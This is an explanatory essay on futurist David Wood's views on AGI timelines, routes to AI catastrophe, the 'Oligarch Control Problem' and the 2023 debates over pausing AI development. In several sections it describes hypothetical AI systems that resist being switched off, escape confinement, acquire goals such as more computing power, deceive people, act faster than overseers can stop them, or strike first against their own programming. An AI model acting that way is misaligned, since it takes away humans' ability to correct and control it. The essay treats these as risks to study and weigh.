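# David Wood on AGI timelines, catastrophic risk and pausing AI development

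## Who is David Wood, and when does he think AGI could arrive?

David Wood is a British futurist and former smartphone software executive who writes and speaks about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He chairs London Futurists, a group that holds public discussions on emerging technology, and he wrote *The Singularity Principles* (2022), a book about managing technologies that could do enormous good and harm. Most of his work on AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI as capable as people in every area. Wood thinks AGI could arrive within decades, possibly within years, and that it could go catastrophically wrong. Since August 2025 he has also held that pausing its development matters more than working out how to govern it.

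Wood came to the subject from software engineering, not AI research. In *Preview*, a trailer for one of his public talks, Wood (2018) said he had seen how hard it is to control very complicated system software during twenty-five years in mobile computing and smartphones. He co-founded Symbian, which made an operating system for early smartphones. According to his speaker profile, SwissCognitive's *David Wood*, software from his teams had run on 500 million phones by 2011, and he has chaired London Futurists since 2008. He co-hosts the group's podcast with the writer Calum Chace, and its podcast page lists him as author or lead editor of twelve books. The preface to one of them, Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles*, says he first set out his principles in the last chapter of an earlier book, *Vital Foresight* (2021). Transpolitica, a political project that Wood runs, offers the whole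 of the later book free on its website. He also works part-time as Executive Director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which tests treatments for ageing in mice. In October, in *AGI and Social Coherence*, Wood (2026) urged readers to answer a survey on how AGI could strengthen social coherence by 2035.

In a December 2025 post, Wood defined AGI as AI that matches or outperforms the individual abilities of nearly every human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms the collective abilities of all humanity. The technological singularity is the point at which AI that improves itself passes beyond human understanding and control. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of the 2022 book, Wood adds that the change would take at most perhaps a decade once it began, and that its outcome is practically impossible to foresee. He calls the good outcome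 sustainable superabundance, meaning lasting plenty and good health for everyone. He calls AGI that leads there "beneficial general intelligence" (BGI) and AGI that leads to disaster "catastrophic general intelligence" (CGI).

### The Columbus argument

In July 2018, many critics thought AGI was many decades away, perhaps centuries. Wood (2018) answered them with the example of Columbus in *Christopher Columbus and the surprising future of AI*. Columbus estimated that the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan was about 3,700 km. Learned advisers at European courts correctly put it closer to 20,000 km and turned him down. But his crew sighted land five weeks after leaving the Canaries, because a continent unknown to him and his critics lay in the way.

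Wood accepts that AI sceptics may have ample reason to place AGI many decades away, and he writes that they are "very likely correct" that then-current methods would not be enough to reach it. But he argues that they cannot know what researchers will discover along the way. Researchers looking for AGI might stumble on what he calls an "Artificial Unexpected Intelligence", which would fall short of AGI but still change history. With its help, they might then reach AGI in a few months, days or hours.

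The analogy alone does not support that last step. Landing in the Bahamas did not shorten the trip to Japan, so the idea that an intermediate AI would speed up the rest of the journey needs a separate argument about AI helping to build better AI. One famous voyage that found land is also little evidence of how often such searches find anything. Still, the argument has held up well as a warning against confident dismissal. By December 2022, Wood (2022) reported in *Rethinking* that a run of new AI models had surprised observers, and that old acquaintances now found credible the forecasts they had once doubted.

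The day before the Columbus post, Wood had made a related complaint about the consultancy PwC, which expected AI to create about as many British jobs over twenty years as it displaced. He objected that PwC was treating the AI of ten to fifteen years ahead as a simple extension of current systems. He expected progress to come "slowly, and then quickly", with commercial and military rewards, cheap computing and AI's own contribution to research all speeding it up.

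Two months later, Wood promised his audience reasons why the world could perhaps reach a super AI, one far beyond human capability in every respect, "in as little as ten years", which would be 2028. This claim is about superintelligence, not merely AGI, and Wood presented it as a possibility without giving a probability.

In *The future of AI*, Wood (2020) reported a talk on twelve possible breakthroughs, in which he argued that the best AI in five to ten years would probably include significant conceptual breakthroughs or other game-changing innovations, and would not simply extend the deep neural networks of the day (layered networks of simple units that learn from examples). That window runs from 2025 to 2030, so it is too early to judge the prediction. But in November 2025 Wood described existing AGI development as relying heavily on poorly understood neural networks trained by back propagation,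 the long-established method of adjusting a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. This older approach seems to have gone further than he expected.

By 2022 his list of possible advances had grown to fifteen. The list, in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, the book's chapter on timing, includes synthetic training data, successors to OpenAI's text predictor GPT-3, chips modelled on the brain, quantum computing, and software that can tell causes from correlations. The fifteenth entry is combinations of the others. Wood counts sixteen basic approaches and correctly calculates that they form 120 pairs. He then says that adding a third approach takes the number past five thousand, but sixteen approaches yield only 560 triples. This error doesn't affect his point that nobody can tell beforehand which combination will matter.

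### Why he will not name a date

In the same chapter, Wood imagines that everyone agrees on seven human abilities that AI still lacks, and that one team has a credible idea for supplying one of them. The idea might fall short because the ability proves harder than expected. It might supply only that ability, leaving six to go. Or it might supply several at once, because the seven were less separate than they looked. Since nobody knows how the abilities depend on one another, a list of gaps can't be converted into a number of years.

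The best-known attempt to predict a date for AGI extrapolates from hardware. It combines an estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth in the number of transistors that $1,000 will buy, and concludes that by about 2045 a $1,000 computer would match all human brains put together. In Transpolitica's chapter on the singularity, Wood finds four flaws in this. Transistors are no longer shrinking as fast as they did. Software matters as much as hardware and doesn't improve along a smooth curve. A single advance can lead to many others, as happened with neural networks around 2012. Progress also depends on a society stable enough to keep the research going. Some of these factors would delay AGI and others would hasten it, so together they widen the range of possible dates rather than imply a later one.

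Wood calls confidence in a particular date "singularity timescale determinism". It comes first among the seven faults that make up what he calls the Singularity Shadow, in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*. The others are:

- certainty that the outcome will be good (or that it will be bad)
- hype for particular methods, people or companies
- playing down the risks in order to get the benefits sooner
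- using the word "singularity" for several different ideas
- opposing all regulation on principle
- neglecting nearer dangers such as climate change because AGI will supposedly dwarf or solve them.

He thinks the Shadow does harm in two ways. Enthusiasts make claims they cannot support, and critics who notice the bad claims dismiss the whole subject. Date-setting also encourages fatalism in people who might otherwise try to influence how AGI arrives. In *Ostriches and AGI risks*, Wood (2023) told people who share his worries that they had been too ready to ally with such enthusiasts and should stop.

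Wood does still give probabilities. In the Shadow chapter he writes that there are "grounds for saying" that AGI has around a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and around a 50% chance by 2050. That leaves about 40% for the two decades between, and 50% for after 2050 or never. His phrasing is looser than a personal forecast, and elsewhere in the book he warns that even statistical estimates are "fraught with difficulty", but it is still fair to hold him to these figures. They agree with the chapter on urgency, where he treats AGI by 2030 as a credible scenario but not the most likely one, and arrival before 2050 as more credible.

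In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood uses aviation to show how badly experts can misjudge technological progress. In 1902 the physicist Lord Kelvin told a newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, but in 1919 Alcock and Brown flew the Atlantic non-stop. Wood suggests that what looks like a century of work on AGI might similarly take ten years. That is possible, but he chose the example knowing how it ended, and it would be just as easy to list technologies that arrived decades late.

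Wood also declines to say how long AGI would take to become superintelligent. He draws on an argument by I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. Wood says the argument assumes only that some improvements remain possible and that the human brain is not the upper limit of intelligence. If both assumptions hold, AI can eventually pass the human level, but not necessarily within weeks or months. The speed depends on whether the bottleneck is quick to change, such as code, or slow, such as experiments with new hardware. Wood concedes this and says only that nobody should count on progress being slow.

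Wood wants action now even if AGI is twenty or thirty years away. In the chapter on urgency, he argues that the world could need much of that time to understand and adopt rules for AGI, because powerful interests would have to change course. He compares this to climate change, where decades passed between the first warnings and serious action. This is probably his strongest argument about timing, since it doesn't depend on AGI being close, though it assumes that people can write useful rules for a technology that does not exist yet.

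### The 2022 timeline

Wood does give a date for every event in one document, *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, which he posted on his blog, dw2, in May 2022, but it is easy to misread. In the timeline, AI passes the Turing test in 2033 by passing for human in conversation. In 2036 the last major sceptic, an Ivy League philosophy professor, accepts that AGI exists, and in 2038 AGI raises its own IQ a hundredfold.

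The 2036 entry is no guide to when Wood expected AGI, because it comes from fiction he wrote for a worldbuilding competition. The competition was run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its rules set the story in 2045, required AGI to have existed for at least five years by then, and ruled out major wars and dystopias, so every entrant had to have AGI arrive by 2040 and turn out well. A companion piece, dw2 (2022), *Timeline to 2045*, answers the organisers' question about how such a world had kept AGI safe. In it, Wood credits a global safety project built around his own principles.

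The entries do show what he found plausible in 2022. For 2031 he imagined an AI that discovers and explains a profound new way of looking at mathematics, "DeepMath", which leads to new theories of fundamental physics. For 2035 he imagined a novel written entirely by an AI topping the *New York Times* bestseller list.

Some people still share the scepticism of the timeline's 2036 professor. In September 2026 Wood wrote that he was baffled by people on social media who kept insisting that AIs have no understanding at all. The timeline's early entries on politics have proved inaccurate. In the timeline, the G7 becomes a league of sixteen democracies in 2023, and riots provoked by AI-generated fake news kill more than 10,000 people that year and win Wood's principles a wider hearing, but neither event happened.

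### Asking a different question

In October 2023 Wood tried to get away from "when will AGI be created?" altogether. Wood (2023), in *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI*, proposed to sideline the terms AGI and ASI in favour of three kinds of AI that he defined by what they could do to the world:

- PCAI, "potentially catastrophic AI", is powerful enough to play a central role in the rapid deaths of, say, more than 100 million people.
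- SEMTAI, "science, engineering, and medicine transforming AI", could deliver such things as cheap treatments for cancer and ageing, or abundant clean energy.
- PHUAI, "potentially humanity-usurping AI", could evade human attempts to constrain it and take charge of the planet's future with little regard for people. It is a special case of PCAI.

He asks when each kind is likely to arrive and what people should do about it. He considers how to stop the catastrophic kind from actually causing a catastrophe, how to get the scientific kind sooner without hastening the other two, and how to keep the usurping kind from taking over.

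The change is useful because arguments about AGI tend to get stuck on whether a machine truly understands anything or has real emotions, and an AI could help to kill 100 million people without anyone settling those questions. PCAI also covers cases that a date for AGI would miss, such as a malicious group misusing a system well short of AGI, or a well-meaning company releasing one too quickly.

But Wood gave no dates for any of the three. He also admitted that the types will have much in common and will be hard to tell apart, which makes it difficult to see how anyone could forecast them separately, let alone speed one up and hold the others back. He did not keep to the new terms himself. By July 2024 he was writing about AGI again, and his December 2025 definitions use AGI and ASI.

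### His dates since 2024

In *Anticipating AGI 2024*, a post from that July, Wood (2024) compared large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the earthquake that damaged Pompeii in 62 AD, seventeen years before Vesuvius destroyed the city. The eruption stands for the moment when AI can improve itself with little or no human help. His point was that people felt the first shock and carried on as before. He did not suggest that the gap would be seventeen years this time, and the post gives no date for AGI.

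Wood was more specific about timing in an August 2025 post, where he called for public attention to how superintelligent AI could bring catastrophe "within just a few decades or even within years". He ended a diagram of possible futures at 2045, but called the year "just a ballpark choice" and added that a wonderful or dreadful singularity could come a lot sooner.

Wood's views on timelines have changed less than the technology has. He has consistently treated an early arrival as possible without calling it likely. In 2018 he thought superintelligence was possible by 2028. In 2022 he thought AGI was credible by 2030, with superintelligence perhaps very shortly afterwards, and in 2025 he was still speaking of years or decades.

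A reader could agree with Wood's 2022 view that AGI was unlikely by 2030 and still find his case for urgency persuasive. He bases it on the one-in-ten chance that AGI arrives early and on how long it takes the world to reach agreement.

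## How does Wood think AI could cause a catastrophe, and how likely is it?

Wood's case for urgency also depends on AI being able to do enormous harm. In *Against Contractionism*, an essay in Mindplex Magazine, he explained that by "catastrophe" he means anything that kills large numbers of people who are alive today, so a disaster that most of humanity survived would still count. He also rejected longtermism, the view that the needs of vast numbers of future people can outweigh those of people now living.

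### The minimum conditions

In early 2023 Wood complained that people kept dismissing the danger by attacking a single assumption. Some pointed out that Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was slowing down. Others said that no sensible designer would build an AI obsessed with paperclips, the subject of a well-known thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?*, responded by listing only what he thought a catastrophe would need. It would take a software system that:

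1. can influence events in the real world, if only by putting psychological pressure on people
2. can reach physical mechanisms capable of seriously harming humans, directly or indirectly
3. behaves in ways that people may fail to understand or foresee
4. can predict what people will do and carry out countermeasures
5. acts fast enough, or secretly enough, to do its damage before anyone can switch it off or alter it.

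Wood's list doesn't include sentience, because a system could do all of this without feeling anything. It also leaves out Moore's Law, since none of the conditions requires chips to improve at a particular rate, and a "fast take-off", in which an AI improves itself to superhuman levels very quickly. The fifth condition mentions speed, but only relative to the people trying to stop the system, so software that took decades to develop could still meet it.

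Wood wrote "software" instead of "AI" to avoid an argument about whether machines are really intelligent. Everyone accepts that software exists and that it can do harm when it has bugs or when somebody hacks it. His examples include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities by speeding them up, and WannaCry, malware that disabled hospital equipment in 2017. Both had serious effects in the real world, but neither worked out for itself how people would respond, so they provide little evidence about the fourth condition.

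A reader, Nikos Helios, commented that the fourth condition might not be necessary, and he seems to be right. An AI that had predicted nothing could still launch fifty harmful plans at once, and people might fail to stop one or two of them.

Wood then challenged anyone who dismisses the risk to defend at least one of four claims: that all such systems will have utterly reliable constraints, that all of them will stay within human understanding, that none will learn to anticipate people, or that all will choose on their own to avoid seriously harming people. Some people hope to keep control by merging with software. Wood asked them how human minds would keep pace with software that isn't confined by a skull, and why enhanced people would be safe, given that some of the most dangerous people alive are highly intelligent. Others hope that a clever enough AI will discover true moral principles.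 He asked them why it would obey those principles, and why the principles would protect eight billion people rather than just a few in "a kind of future 'zoo'".

This is a fair challenge to someone who says a catastrophe cannot happen. It is too demanding for someone who thinks one is merely unlikely, because that view doesn't require every system to be safe. Wood's conditions make a good case that software could cause a catastrophe, but they don't establish how likely that is.

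### Four kinds of failure

In February 2023 Wood also proposed to retire the paperclip example and tell more believable stories about how things could go wrong, starting from dangers that even sceptics sometimes worry about. He named an arms race in autonomous weapons, malware that escapes its makers' control, attempts to engineer the climate, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, corporations that chase clicks, and automated trolls that stir up hatred. He would then add to each danger AI of growing power and autonomy that its operators only partly understand.

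In an April 2025 essay, Wood grouped the routes to catastrophe into four families:

- angry, alienated or frustrated people misuse AI
- naive, overconfident or reckless people use it carelessly
- AI operates beyond human understanding and control
- autonomous AI adopts alien ways of reasoning and an alien ethics, in which human wellbeing may count for very little.

The first two begin with human failings, and Wood insists that the danger does not come from AI alone. He argues that people in their worst moments do more damage with more powerful technology, and points to mass shootings, pilots who deliberately crash full airliners, and a cult's release of poison on a city's underground railway.

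He gives six ways AI could make this worse. Automation could put more people out of work and leave them bitter. People who profit from outrage could use AI to convince others that their situation is appalling and that some despised group is to blame. AI could then help people seeking revenge to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Because many AI systems are opaque, an attack might do far more damage than the attacker intended, as malware sometimes has. An AI strongly committed to its goal would resist being switched off, so a local attack could become a global one. Finally, a fast-evolving attack could strike at things all of civilisation relies on, including financial systems, information networks, hair-trigger weapons and human biology.

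Some of these effects would increase the number of people willing and able to attack, while others would increase the damage from each attack. If both doubled, the expected harm would rise fourfold. But Wood doesn't measure any of the six, so he gives reasons why the risk might grow but not by how much. He also leaves out defence here, although AI can help people find malware or design vaccines too, and his February 2023 post had included using AI as part of the solution among the grounds for hope.

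### The Oligarch Control Problem

In December 2025 Wood added a danger that does not fit neatly into the four families. He argued that the few people who control near-AGI systems could become as hard to restrain as the systems themselves. He called this the "Oligarch Control Problem" and said it deserves as much attention as the AI control problem, which is how to keep control over AI that is more capable than people.

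The problem begins when AGI can do almost every job better than a human. Most people then have no economic value and depend on the goodwill of AGI's owners. Wood calls this the economic singularity. At the technological singularity, superintelligent AI makes all the key decisions and even the owners lose their power.

One hope Wood considers false, for both oligarchs and superintelligences, is that rivals will keep each other in check. There could be plenty for everyone, but each rival would have reason to fear an attack by the others, especially if a new advance could briefly put one of them ahead. Wood expects this to make a first strike tempting. He had made a similar point about nuclear war that April, imagining a superintelligence that struck first on behalf of its own military, despite its programming, because it expected an enemy's superintelligence to do the same.

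Wood also argues against relying on moral education to keep oligarchs decent, or on machines having no survival instinct because they did not evolve. He says that power tends to corrupt people, and that their motives can change when their survival is at stake. An AI with any goal has a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both would help it reach that goal. He adds that incentives alone could push oligarchs and superintelligences to put themselves first, even if the oligarchs aren't especially bad people and the superintelligences aren't hostile by nature.

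The comparison works well for incentives but less well for power, because human owners still need employees, suppliers and the tolerance of governments, at least until AGI can replace them. This is consistent with Wood's view that both problems will be far easier to solve well before the relevant singularity. Solving one problem could also make the other worse. If engineers learned to make AGI perfectly obedient, they would remove much of the danger from the AI itself but give its owners more power than ever.

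Some of the outcomes Wood fears here would not be catastrophes by his own definition. A war between the owners of AGI could kill enormous numbers of people, but if the owners kept most of the wealth, the result would be unjust without necessarily involving mass death.

### Adding or multiplying

In June 2023 Wood disagreed with the philosopher Max More about how to estimate the risk. More's essay *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* had quoted a list of conditions from *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, by the writer Rohit Krishnan at Strange Loop Canon. Krishnan adapts the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying a series of factors.

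Krishnan's formula for "Scary AI" has nine factors, eight of which were on More's list. The AI must have real intelligence, have goals of its own, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. Krishnan reasons that the absence of any one of these could save us. For example, if the AI were not unique, competing AIs might hold it back, and if it could not deceive people, they could see what it intended and switch it off.

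Wood objected that this covers only one way for things to go wrong. An AI might have a design flaw, somebody might hack it or configure it badly, it might meet conditions its creators didn't expect, or it might interact with other AIs in unforeseen ways. Since there are many routes to catastrophe, he argued, we should add their probabilities rather than multiply them.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If catastrophe requires eight independent conditions and each has a 50% chance of holding, its probability is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If there are instead four independent routes to catastrophe and each has a 5% chance, the probability that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Adding the four probabilities would give 20%, but addition is exact only if no two routes can both lead to catastrophe. Otherwise it counts some cases more than once, and with thirty routes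 at 5% each it would give an impossible 150%.

But the gap between 0.4% and 18.5% comes partly from the numbers chosen. Eight conditions at 90% each would give 43%. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. An intelligent AI with its own goals is probably more likely to deceive people than one without them, so the probability of each condition should depend on those already met. Treating the eight as independent would then understate the risk.

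Wood's method can exaggerate the risk in a similar way, because each route may need several conditions, just as his own five minimum conditions must all be met. If each of four independent routes needed three independent conditions, each with a 50% chance, the total risk would be about 41%, but it would fall to about 1.6% if each route needed eight. Wood also wrote in his reply to More that a catastrophe would come from "a combination of adverse developments in two or more of the factors" on his slide. If a catastrophe required at least two of four independent failures, each with a 5% chance, the total risk would be 1.4%.

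The sensible method is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions within each route and then combine the routes. Wood has a good point about which conditions each route needs. Krishnan's formula would leave out a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a pathogen, because that AI doesn't need to be unique, improve itself or have an alien morality.

More replied three days later in a comment on the post, saying he had been uneasy about multiplying and had presented his own list of obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He still thought this approach was mostly right for the AI doom scenario, but for the full range of risks, he wrote, "your additive approach makes a lot of sense". So they had largely been discussing different risks. More's concession is no reason to think an AI takeover more likely, and a takeover would probably still need many of Krishnan's conditions.

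### Adam Becker and the meaning of uncertainty

Wood was much harsher in July 2025 about *More Everything Forever*, a book by the science writer Adam Becker that attacks the grand visions of technology billionaires. Becker calls the idea of a technological singularity "unscientific", "specious", "imaginary" and "hypothetical". According to Wood, Becker argues that superintelligence would require us to understand and copy the human brain, which we are far from doing, partly because individual neurons may do significant computation of their own. He also argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of, and that exponential trends such as Moore's Law slow down or stop.

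Becker has good reasons to distrust confident forecasts, since exponential trends do end and intelligence does have many parts. Wood also agrees with him that many technology leaders overestimate their abilities outside their own fields, and that it would probably be very bad for most people if these leaders kept gaining power. Five months later, Wood made their power the subject of his Oligarch Control Problem.

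But these points don't show that dangerous AI is impossible. Wood replies that developers now grow AI systems through training and haven't needed to copy the brain. Progress doesn't have to be exponential either, as long as AI eventually becomes able to improve the design of further AI. And an AI could be dangerous without having every part of human intelligence, if it were good enough at observing, predicting, planning and learning from the results. Wood imagines chimpanzees reassuring themselves that no single quantity explains how humans outperform them. Wood's replies are more convincing than Becker's objections, which, at least as Wood presents them, concern assumptions that Wood had already left out of his minimum conditions.

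Wood's most important complaint is that Becker treats AI safety advocates who won't give a precise probability of disaster as if they were unconcerned. Wood compares this to the way some people deny the danger of climate change. They point to disagreements among forecasts and conclude that there is plenty of time, although nobody knows where the tipping points are. Wood writes that "the unpredictability makes things worse, not better."

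Wood is right that uncertainty is no reason for calm. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average is 10%, and anyone deciding how much to spend on safety should use that figure rather than 1% or 19%. The comparison with climate change supports acting before we are certain, but it can't be used to estimate how large the risk from AGI is. Climate scientists have temperature records and geological evidence of sudden changes in the past, while there is no such record for AGI.

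### What Wood's numbers mean

Wood has put some numbers on these risks, but not all of them are estimates of probability. In February 2023 he wrote about a May and June 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics. Of these, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That figure is the share of researchers who found such a catastrophe plausible, not the probability they gave it.

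Wood wished the survey had asked about a shorter period. More time makes it more likely that someone will build AGI, but if AGI comes soon, safety research is more likely to be primitive. Wood then supposed, "for the sake of the argument", that the risk of an AI-induced global catastrophe by 2038 was 1 in 10. He used the figure to contrast people who would accept those odds with people who would work to improve them, and put himself in the second group. He did not derive it from the survey or offer it as a forecast. It is also separate from his 2022 figure of around 10% for AGI arriving by 2030.

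In August 2025, Wood published a diagram for people who ask for his P(doom), the probability that AI leads to a global catastrophe. It separates a world that pauses its rush to build AGI from one that keeps rushing. He said catastrophe was possible in both cases but much more likely if the rush continued. He put the chance of a pause at around 2/3 and calculated a 1/12 chance that the world would be relatively unchanged by 2045. He called the diagram's figures "just ballpark estimates".

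If p is the probability of a pause, the two cases combine as follows:

P(doom) = p × P(doom if pause) + (1 − p) × P(doom if rush)

Wood's written commentary on the diagram doesn't give either conditional probability, and the 2/3 and the 1/12 alone don't determine his overall P(doom). The values in the first two columns below are therefore invented. The other columns show how the total changes if p falls from Wood's 2/3 to 0.01, the figure one of his online critics proposed.

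| Doom if pause (invented) | Doom if rush (invented) | P(doom) with p = 2/3 | P(doom) with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 8.3% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 23.3% | 49.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 40.0% | 79.4% |

In each row, the total rises by about 66% of the gap between the first two columns. Wood thinks that rushing is much more dangerous than pausing, so the chance of a pause makes a difference to his P(doom). Anyone who agrees with him about the dangers, but thinks that a pause has only a 1% chance, should be considerably more worried than he is.

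## How did Wood respond to the calls for a pause in 2023 and 2024?

Wood was as worried about AI as many of the people who wanted to stop its development, but in 2023 and 2024 a pause was not his main demand. He wanted better politics and firmer control over the companies building AI. As late as February 2024, he described limits on computing hardware as a way to gain time, not a full solution (Wood, 2024, *Notes from BGI24*).

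### Before the open letter

In December 2022 Wood distinguished between people keeping control of an AGI after building it, which he thought was probably impossible, and society controlling the companies and other organisations that might build one. He called both "profoundly hard", but thought the second was less hard and more urgent. His 21 principles mainly address the second.

Wood had argued in his book that an AGI could not remain a mere adviser. People would be too slow to approve every decision, and a clever AI would acquire goals of its own, such as getting more computing power, and then escape its confinement. He now thought the idea of an advisory AI deserved another look. AIs with direct access to real-world controls could be kept narrow, while more general AIs only gave advice. But competition would push developers to make the narrow systems cleverer, and nobody knew how to stop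 the advisers from developing goals. His best hope was still an AGI whose own goals favoured human wellbeing, so that it wouldn't matter if people could not control it.

Wood had just said that society could control companies, and a pause is an example of such control. Yet he was dismissive when he discussed stopping AI two months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about AGI, had said in an interview that it might be only 3 to 15 years away. Wood sorted people's reactions to such warnings into denial, sabotage, trust and hustle.

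Yudkowsky suggested that the world destroy the server farms used to train AI, or pay the best researchers to do nothing. Wood classed both ideas as sabotage. He argued that AGI might emerge unexpectedly from improvements to narrow systems, such as software for checking facts or recognising emotions. A halt would therefore have to cover companies, secret military groups, open-source programmers and North Korean hackers. He called this "a very tall order", especially since many researchers would refuse money to stop because they believe that AI could cure cancer.

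The word "sabotage" fits destroying server farms, but not paying people to stay at home. Wood's argument shows only that a partial halt would leave some routes to AGI open, and such a halt could still close the best-funded ones.

Wood's example of trust was Ben Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, where Wood is now Foresight Advisor. Goertzel wanted people to build compassionate AGIs and work with them. Wood saw some grounds for hope in this, but he agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that engineers must discuss how a system could fail in order to prevent failures.

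Wood put himself in "camp hustle", which meant working quickly on practical questions. He wanted to know why the safety initiatives that followed conferences in 2015 and 2017 had achieved so little, how to make AI easier to interpret, and whether there were "middle ways" of monitoring AI worldwide without an autocratic world government. The last question was partly a reply to people who argued that the risk from AGI couldn't be so bad, because only a world government could stop AGI and such a government would be terrible. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the danger of a remedy doesn't make the original risk any smaller.

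### What the open letter asked for

A month later, on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a much narrower proposal. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to begin immediately, include all the key developers and be verifiable. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

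During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside auditors were to enforce the rules. The signatories also wanted developers to help governments set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter did not cover all AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that most research could continue, people could keep using existing products, and only a very small number of developers could train anything larger than GPT-4. The institute suggested that the pause might apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. It also admitted that the wider reforms would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

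Wood's February argument is a weak objection to the letter because he had opposed stopping everyone, including lone programmers, while the institute wanted only to stop a few companies from training giant models, which is very expensive. But his point about unexpected routes still applies, since a rule about giant models would not prevent someone from reaching AGI with smaller ones.

The labs did not pause. In September the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) counted more than 30,000 signatories and pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law.

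### The debate on Wood's podcast

Wood and his co-host, Calum Chace, had already discussed GPT-4 on 29 March in the episode *GPT-4 and the Two Singularities* (2023). Its listed topics include "the infeasibility of the idea of AGI relinquishment", where "relinquishment" means deciding to give up building AGI. Wood and Chace then invited three guests with different views.

The first was Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, in *Against pausing AI research, with Pedro Domingos* (2023). According to Chace, in *Should AI research be paused?*, Domingos thought that AGI was about a hundred years away, "give or take an order of magnitude", so the letter's alarm was out of proportion. He thought it laughable to expect experts and regulators to make AI safe in six months when they had not agreed in decades on how to regulate the internet. He argued that the nearer dangers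 were stupid AI, which needs to become cleverer, and criminals, who would keep improving their tools during a pause. He compared a pause to forbidding better police cars while criminals drove ever faster.

Domingos makes a strong point about the six months. His police-car comparison is weaker, because criminals were not about to train a model larger than GPT-4, and defenders would still have been free to improve everything else. He also argues that people can control a powerful AI because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. That is true of a sudoku but less clearly true of an economic plan or a new drug, where a fatal flaw might not appear for years.

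The next guest, Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, argued in London Futurists' *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier* that AGI may be impossible and that AI will remain unable to do some important jobs. If he is right, there is one less reason for a pause. But the signatories were also worried about propaganda and lost jobs, and an AI can cause both without being able to do everything a person can.

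Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and had led much of the software engineering for Skype, then defended the letter in *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn* (2023). The conversation covered a possible limit of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for training a model, compulsory advance registration of large training runs, and regimes, criminals and companies that might ignore a pause. The list of topics includes the reply that "100 million dollar projects become even harder when they are illegal". This is a good answer to the worry that a few people would cheat, as long as training a dangerous model remains that expensive.

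Another topic was "hardware overhang", the main way a pause could backfire. If chips keep improving while developers wait, somebody could make a sudden leap once the pause ends. A pause on training alone would not prevent this.

### Where Wood and Chace disagreed

On 3 May the two hosts gave their own opinions in London Futurists' *GPT*, promising "some friendly disagreements". Chace set out nine propositions and questions as the framework for their discussion, in roughly these terms:

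1. AGI is possible, and may come soon.
2. It could threaten human existence even if it is not conscious.
3. There are four possible outcomes, "Cease", "Control", "Consent" and "Catastrophe".
4. A pause is possible if enough of the public demands one.
5. The fear that China would catch up is not a good objection.
6. A six-month pause would most likely become indefinite.
7. It is doubtful whether anyone can make superintelligent AI safe.
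8. Bad actors might ignore a moratorium.
9. Giving up advanced AI would mean a tragic loss of benefits.

Under "Cease", people stop developing advanced AI. Under "Control", they either give it goals that match theirs or find a way to restrain it, permanently. Under "Consent", a superintelligence that nobody controls likes people enough to let them live as they wish, and may help them.

Chace had thought a pause was impossible, because no company or army would accept falling behind. He changed his mind when he sensed that most people outside the AI industry would impose one if they could. He was less worried about China because its government dislikes powerful technology that it doesn't control, and had already told its companies to slow their work on large language models. But the Chinese government might still want powerful AI for its own use, even if it distrusts public chatbots.

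According to Chace, Wood thought that AI safety "may be achievable, at least to some degree", whereas Chace feared that it was not and put his hopes in Consent.

This difference matters because a pause gives researchers time to make AI safer, if they can. If they can't, a temporary pause only delays both the danger and the benefits, and only a permanent ban would help. Wood had a better reason than Chace to want a pause, but that doesn't show that he supported this one. The episode's notes describe two versions of Control, one at full speed and one "with the help of a temporary pause", but don't attribute either to him.

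The two men's views were also closer than their disagreement suggests. The notes mention choosing an AI's initial configuration to make Consent more likely. In February Wood had asked whether people could "tilt the landscape" so that an AGI would be more likely to adopt values that protect human flourishing. Both ideas rely on influencing a machine before it escapes control.

### The third option and the canaries

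Wood explained his position more fully in June 2023, in the same reply to Max More that covered their dispute about probabilities. He thought More had offered only two choices, to stop advanced AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. Wood proposed a third, "responsible development", and denied believing that everyone was doomed "unless we stop all development of advanced AI".

Wood imagined travellers who see a beautiful valley beyond a dangerous river. They could turn back or plunge in, but they could also look for a safer crossing or build a bridge. For AI, this meant studying how it could fail, learning from past regulation and identifying dangers that had no precedent. Wood also answered More's complaint that precautionary rules prevent people from learning by trial and error. He said regulators should allow mistakes whose harm would be local and be much stricter about anything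 that could cause global ruin.

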